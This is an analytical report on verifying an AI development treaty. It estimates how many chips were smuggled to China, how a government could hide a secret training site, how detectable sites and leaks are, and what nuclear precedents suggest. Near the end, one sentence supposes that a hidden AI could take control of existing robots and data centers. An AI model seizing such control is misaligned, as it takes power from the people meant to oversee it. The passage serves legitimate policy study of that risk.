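The two results agree fairly well, but they share some evidence, since the same chips can appear in a smuggling case and in a vendor's stock. Averaging them narrows the range, which is justified only if their errors are independent. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, earlier estimated 452,000, but it and Epoch AI both borrowed from the same model by another research group, the Center for a New American Security.

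American officials had a much lower estimate in mid-2025, believing that about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with the investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. The Supermicro case alone involved about 80,000 chips, by Epoch AI's count. If even half of those went to China, the officials' estimate was far too low.

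A verifier could not locate the chips from even a precise total, because the calculation uses prices, vendors and court cases, but no addresses. Even in a single case, investigators can lose track of the servers after they cross the first border. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore's law minister could not say whether the servers his country was investigating in March 2025 had stayed in Malaysia.

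The total also does not show how many chips any one buyer has. Vendors told the New York Times that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. Supplying the reference site would take more than 300 orders of the usual size, or 50 orders of 2,000. A government buying at that scale would probably need several big suppliers like those in the Supermicro case, and each could be a source for the verifier.

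### What a government can hide

Smugglers leave traces because they need customers and credit. Vendors advertise, borrowers list their servers as collateral, and foreign manufacturers want payment through foreign banks. A government can avoid many of these traces if it buys domestically with its own money.

The reference site's chips would cost about $3 billion. China announced a defense budget of about $246 billion for 2025, so buying all the chips in a single year would take little more than 1 percent of it. The United States publishes totals for its intelligence spending but doesn't disclose most of what the money buys. Either country could hide a few billion dollars in such a budget, as the United States hid the cost of the Manhattan Project.

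Buying domestic chips would involve no foreign seller and leave no customs record. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from its own factories and lawful imports. The reference site would need 8 percent of that. A government could order a chipmaker to deliver part of its output to the military, and the transfer would not need to appear in any loan registry. The country's central bank could pay the chipmaker in local currency, so no money would pass through New York.

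However, Chinese chip factories have relied on imported machines and memory, so their foreign suppliers can estimate how many chips they could produce. If a factory declared far fewer, the verifier would have a reason to ask where the rest went, though defective chips or idle machines could also explain the difference.

A government that needs smuggled foreign chips gives up most of these advantages. It depends on brokers who falsify customs forms and have other customers, and it must go back to them whenever its spares run out. State ownership alone does not keep a purchase secret either. A leasing arm of AVIC, China's state-backed aerospace and defense group, financed 128 of the servers that Reuters found in the central bank's registry.

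### What public tenders still reveal

Armies buy most ordinary goods through public tenders because competition lowers prices and makes corruption harder. CSET, a Georgetown research center, has used these tenders to study the Chinese military. Its report *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 24 contracts from 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. It found no public orders for advanced AI chips designed in China. The military may not have wanted any at the time, or may have bought them under secret contracts.

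Ninety-seven chips would fill about 12 servers. The contracts are useful because they name buyers and intermediaries, but they cover far too few chips to equip the reference site. For a 2025 study of the military's suppliers, CSET collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, so the military was still publishing many of its smaller purchases after years of foreign attention.

Universities are similarly open. The American research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro servers imply a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the median estimate of smuggled chips would be worth nearly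 $12 billion, almost 900 times the value of those shipments. Open records therefore capture only a tiny part of the trade, probably the part handled most carelessly.

Plans for new buildings can reveal far more chips than purchase records do. In July 2025, Bloomberg found permits and tenders for 39 data centers in western China that together called for 115,000 H100s and H200s. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that about 80,500 of them were for one state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. That site would be nearly as large as the reference site, and local authorities had approved documents that gave its location and the type of banned chip it would use.

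But the developers had only said what they hoped to install. Nvidia replied that asking for restricted chips online is not the same as building a working data center. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts to provide computing power. A verifier could use such plans to decide where to look, then use satellite images or an inspection to check whether the hardware had arrived.

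Some building plans can indicate what kind of chips a site will use, even if they don't name them. The Shanghai project's developers gave its intended computing power and its energy supply. Bloomberg concluded that Chinese chips would struggle to provide that much computing with so little energy. A government could reveal its chips in the same way if it classified their purchase but let a local office publish the building plans.

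Suppliers can also expose a customer by reporting to their shareholders. In 2023, the listed manufacturer Jiangsu Lettall named the Shanghai center as a location for a server-rental business it had invested in. A secret program can forbid such disclosures, but investors might then ask who the customer is if a listed company's revenue jumps without explanation.

### Monitoring chip purchases like money laundering

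Anti-money laundering (AML) rules in most countries require banks to check who their customers are, watch for unusual transfers and report suspicious ones to a government office. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short online post, proposes something similar for AI hardware. It suggests combining satellite images with public records of company ownership, purchases, shipments, construction, electricity and water use, and hiring. Links between these sources could reveal a hidden data center that no single one would expose. Its author calls the idea "very raw" and took the list of possible data sources from an AI model.

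The smuggling cases support the idea of searching several kinds of records together. Megaspeed's shortage of cash, Kezhan's odd customs form and Hao Global's deposit each appeared in a different kind of record. Someone who could search all of them might have become suspicious much sooner than an investigator with only one. The post relies on public data, but its comparison with money laundering would be exact only if banks and chip sellers shared private records.

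False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose sellers report 20,000 large orders a year and 20 of them are for a secret training site. A system that flags 80 percent of those 20 orders and 2 percent of the others would produce 16 correct alarms and about 400 false ones. Financial monitoring already has this problem. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up in detail.

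Many of the false alarms would come from real smuggling, because as long as export controls remain in force, smugglers will use shell companies and false paperwork to supply ordinary commercial data centers. A verifier looking for treaty violations would have to distinguish these purchases from those for a secret government site, which might use the same brokers. Letting owners declare chips without penalty at the start of an agreement could make this easier, because commercial buyers would no longer have to hide hardware they already owned.

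The verifier might also lack access to the records that matter most. Even Malaysia's trade minister had to ask Nvidia publicly in November 2026 to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its background checks on them. China would not have to keep its loan registry open to foreigners. Companies can also remove information once they know someone is looking. Fortune Global's website went offline after The Wire China emailed its apparent parent company. A monitoring system should therefore save copies of public records before anyone publishes an accusation based on them.

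Monitoring would also depend on sellers who lose money when they refuse a customer. Nvidia insisted for years that there was no black market for its products. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether the company knew whom it was supplying, and it has since set up an export control committee. Supermicro's compliance staff raised concerns, but colleagues allegedly overruled them. Sellers would be more reliable if they had to report suspicious orders directly to the verifier, because a manager with a sales target could not then release an order without the verifier knowing about it.

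When suppliers act against smuggling, they may also harm many lawful customers. In late November 2026, Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. A halt like this makes smuggling through those countries harder, but it also gives buyers a reason to switch to a supplier that shares no information with the verifier.

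## AI 2040's covert project: estimating the chance of detection

Smuggling records can show roughly how many chips have gone missing, but a verifier also needs to know how likely it is to find whoever is using them. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate this for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published on July 9, 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their chips and pause training, then resume under mutual inspection. Neither trusts the other, so the AI Futures Project had to estimate how much computing power China could hide before the agreement began. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, credits this part of the work to Brendan Halstead, one of the scenario's six authors.

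### What China could hide

The scenario's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both governments are competent. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so even the low end is twice the size of the reference site.

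| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Low end, 0.1 percent | 200,000 | 145 days |
| Project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 58 days |
| Median at publication | 1.5 million | 19 days |
| High end, 1.4 percent | 2.8 million | 10 days |

All of these projects would break the highest limit in the draft agreements within five months. But *AI 2040* predicts that a covert project would improve its AI slowly, because about half of the world's chips would be doing lawful AI research. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have one two-hundredth of the computing power used for that research. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports that a hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. A verifier therefore has years to find the site if the goal is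 to preserve the balance of power, but may have only weeks if the goal is to stop every illegal training run.

The estimate of a decade depends on how much a covert project can learn from others. Under Plan A, companies publish almost all of their AI research, so the hidden team could copy their methods but would not gain their chips. AI 2040 therefore favors lawful progress that comes mainly from adding chips. Open publication could also make the project harder to detect, because a team that copies published methods needs fewer well-known researchers.

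One of the authors told a reader that by 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert project remains. They have reliable lie detectors and ways to check what an AI system is doing without exposing private data. The author was less sure about detection without these inventions, but still thought investigators would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. Today's polygraphs cannot screen people reliably, so the higher confidence depends on technology that does not exist yet.

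*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), which the group published a day after the scenario, says of covert projects that "many on our team had different intuitions during the writing process". It still describes the uncertainty as substantial, so the range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent is best treated as the judgment of a few well-informed people.

### Tracing 20 million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start with existing chips. Using Epoch AI's data, they count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

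A million chips is 5 percent of the total, well above the 1.4 percent at the top of the AI 2040 range. The figures differ mainly because Epoch AI had to rely on public information, while the governments in AI 2040 can force companies to provide information. According to Hamamoto, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are the first to declare them. Within a year, investigators account for the chips of every company that holds more than about 2,800. About 1 percent of sales still have no known destination, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had scrapped the chips. Satellite images help find half of these chips, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

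The million missing chips are an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and many small owners probably hold some of them. They will also matter less as the world makes more chips. If the total reaches 200 million by 2029, these old chips will be half a percent of it. A government that wants a competitive secret project will have to divert new chips while other countries are watching sales more closely.

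A verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the chips, or about three million, although it looked only for the largest sites.

### How small a site can be before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten also rate how well each detection method works on sites of different sizes. Their ratings depend mostly on whether a site's cooling and power use look unusual.

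| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could see | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled chillers or cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Hardly ever |

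The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and an intelligence agency may have better images and more analysts.

The reference site is ten times larger than the largest site in the table, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of that size would be hard to hide. They still cannot rule one out, because a government could bury the cooling equipment or put the site next to a factory that already uses a lot of power. AI 2040 describes a Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, where the power supply would need no explanation.

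The chance of detection also depends on what evidence the verifier can get. A verifier can use satellites without anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones give closer views, but a state can keep them out of its airspace. Electricity records would reveal a steady load of 100 megawatts, but the verifier has to get them from a power company that the cheating government may control.

### How likely is somebody to talk?

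Physical traces weaken as a site shrinks, and so does the chance of a leak, because fewer people know about the project. A simple formula gives the chance that at least one of them reveals it:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

N is the number of people who know the secret, t is the number of years, and p is the chance that a given person who knows the secret reveals it in a given year. The chance that one person keeps quiet for a year is 1 − p. For everyone to keep quiet throughout, this has to happen N × t times.

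The result depends heavily on p, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year. If 3,000 people keep a secret for five years, the chance of a leak is 6 percent when p is four in a million and 78 percent when p is one in 10,000.

The best-known estimates of p come from the physicist David Robert Grimes. In 2016, he studied three secrets that had come out: surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. His estimates ranged from about four in a million to about 250 in a million. Readers pointed out that some of his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible, and the journal published a correction that year.

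Grimes studied only secrets that had come out, so his values of p are probably too high for secrets in general, even with the mathematics corrected. But his lowest value is too low for people who know a secret, because he counted the NSA's entire staff of about 30,000, most of whom knew nothing about the surveillance program.

The Soviet biological weapons program shows how much this second problem matters. Perhaps 210 of its roughly 30,000 workers officially knew that the work was for weapons, and Pasechnik defected 18 years after the order that founded the program.

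| Case | People | Years | Known leakers | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet program, everyone | 30,000 | 18 | 1 | 2 in a million |
| Soviet program, only those officially told | 210 | 18 | 1 | 260 in a million |
| Los Alamos, all residents | 6,000 | 2.5 | 4 | 270 in a million |

These rates come from one defector and four spies, so the true rates could easily be several times higher or lower. They also leave out secrets that never came out. Even so, a p of one in 10,000 seems more realistic than four in a million for people who know they are breaking an agreement.

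The reference site would employ 215 to 545 people, counting its engineers, technicians, guards and support staff.

| People who know | Time | Chance of a leak if p is 4 in a million | Chance if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 | 1 year | 0.1% | 2% |
| 545 | 1 year | 0.2% | 5% |
| 545 | 5 years | 1% | 24% |
| 3,000 | 5 years | 6% | 78% |

A government that finished training within a year would therefore have a good chance of avoiding a leak from its own staff. Even if p were one in 10,000, the chance of being caught would take about two to five years to reach 10 percent, which might be enough to deter the government. Builders, suppliers and former employees would raise N.

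The formula also treats every leak as equally useful and every person as acting independently. But a cook's rumor may never reach a foreign government, and a verifier may not believe an honest engineer. People also influence each other, so one arrest could scare a whole team into silence, or one resignation over the project's purpose could lead to several more.

### Combining several traces

A leak that proves nothing on its own can still be useful alongside other evidence, because the verifier multiplies the odds that a covert project exists by the strength of each trace.

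Suppose that one in 1,000 large warehouses in a region is a secret training site. These three strengths are invented for one such warehouse:

- It draws a steady 100 megawatts, which is 20 times as likely at a secret site.
- It keeps receiving parts for AI servers, which is ten times as likely.
- Several AI engineers who no longer publish have moved nearby, which is 15 times as likely.

If the traces are independent, the odds become

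1/999 × 20 × 10 × 15 = about 3 to 1,

or a 75 percent chance that the warehouse is a secret site. No single trace would have raised the chance above 2 percent.

But the power use and the server parts are probably not independent. A company that smuggles chips for an ordinary commercial data center would also use a lot of power and order server parts. Once the verifier knows about the power, the deliveries may be only 1.2 times as likely at a secret site as at another site. Replacing the factor of ten with 1.2 lowers the final chance to 26 percent. That might still justify an inspection, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

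Detection methods can share a cause of failure too. Suppose that satellites, chip tracking and human sources each have a 30 percent chance of finding a site. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^3 = 66 percent.

But a government good at hiding chips is probably also good at catching spies. Suppose half of all cheating governments are careless, so each method has a 50 percent chance of detecting them, and half are skilled, so each method has a 10 percent chance. The average for each method is still 30 percent, but the combined chance of detection falls to 57 percent. Against a skilled government, it is only 27 percent. Because careless governments are easier to catch, a verifier that tests its methods mainly on cheaters who were caught will learn mostly about careless ones.

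### Searching through false alarms

Even a good test produces many false alarms when secret sites are rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A screening method that wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent sites would produce about 27 false alarms if applied to 1,325 data centers and about 600 if applied to 30,000.

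If an inspection takes two weeks and the verifier has ten teams, checking 27 sites takes about six weeks. Checking 600 takes more than two years, which is long enough for the reference site to finish its largest run. These counts also leave out buildings that nobody has identified as data centers, where a cheating government would prefer to hide its site.

The verifier can start with the most suspicious sites, but a cheating government can make innocent ones look suspicious by building decoys or spreading false reports. *Espionage in Our AI Future* predicts that AI will make technical intelligence easy to collect, so a verifier may receive far more leads without getting any better at telling which ones are real.

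### What secret nuclear programs suggest

Nuclear programs are the closest precedent, and their record is mixed. The rough count below shows, for six well-known cases, whether foreign governments found the program's main facility before it began working.

| Program | Found in time? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1940s | No | The CIA expected the first bomb test about four years later than it took place |
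| Israel, Dimona | Yes | Foreign governments knew about the site by about 1960 |
| Iraq before 1991 | No | Inspectors learned how large the program was only after the Gulf War |
| Iran, Natanz | Yes | American analysts suspected an enrichment plant before it was finished |
| Iran, Fordow | Yes | American officials say they found it before Iran declared it |
| Syria, al-Kibar reactor | Yes | Israel bombed it in 2007, before it started |

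Detecting four of six programs gives a rate of 67 percent, but this rate is unreliable because it leaves out any programs that are still undiscovered. Including two more programs that stayed secret would lower it to 50 percent. Choosing different known cases would also change it.

Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that inspections, satellites and intercepted communications kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period since the Cold War. The discovery of Iraq's program exposed serious gaps, and inspectors later gained broader powers in countries that agreed to them. Allison and Herzog observe that detection has usually improved in bursts after such crises, while commercial demand continuously improves technologies that can help a cheater. An AI agreement could have the same problem, because a verifier may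 get the money and authority it needs only after missing a site.

AI 2040 also includes a model that subtracts the ability to detect weapons programs from the ability to hide them. Detection starts at 50 and concealment at 20, so detection leads by 30 points. These values are illustrative and reflect the view that inspectors currently have the advantage. The model can show how faster improvement in concealment would change the balance, but it cannot predict how many secret programs inspectors will find.

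A nuclear program also gives investigators more time and more to look for than a secret AI project does. Enriching uranium takes large plants that can release detectable traces, while assembling a bomb can be done in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the uranium and plutonium. An AI agreement can focus on chips in a similar way, since they are hard to make and easier to count than experiments. But a government can use the same chips for many training runs, whereas it has to keep producing nuclear material to expand its arsenal.

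### The case for optimism and the case for doubt

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that espionage would have an over 70 percent chance of uncovering a covert project if the United States and China had already destroyed their most advanced chipmaking machines. The commenter doubted that either government would try to build a secret site, because governments that had gone that far would be watching each other closely and would probably bomb any site they found.

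That commenter also expected most of a hidden project's chips to break after about five years. At the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, about 9 percent a year, 62 percent would still work after five years without repairs. At the 30 percent a year assumed for the supercomputer Titan, only 17 percent would. Chip failures would weaken a long project but might not end it.

A stronger reason for optimism is that a secret AI has to do something visible before it can change the balance of power. A government that used it to design weapons or robots would still need factories to build them, and other countries could notice those factories. This argument works best in a world with little automation. It is weaker under Plan A, where a hidden AI could try to take control of existing robots and data centers, and for cyberattacks, which need no factories.

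Skeptics in the same discussion doubt that fear of AI would prevent cheating. Each government could want a strict limit for everyone else and still gain by secretly exceeding it. If both were more afraid, they might agree on a lower limit that each would still have a reason to break. A defender of the agreement replied that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them, but a verifier cannot depend on that.

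Better algorithms could be a bigger problem than violations of the agreement. If researchers found a much more efficient way to train AI, a secret project could do more with the chips it already had, and satellite images would show no change. One AI 2040 author says that a hidden project with 100,000 chips, the size of the reference site, would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A because lawful projects would keep growing. But if the whole world had stopped developing AI, the same project might improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold over a decade and come within a few years of automating AI research.

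Alexander concludes that countries that don't trust each other can no longer make agreements once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container, and ten people might be enough to run it. Even if each person had a one in 10,000 chance per year of revealing the site, the chance that one of them would do so within five years would be half a percent.
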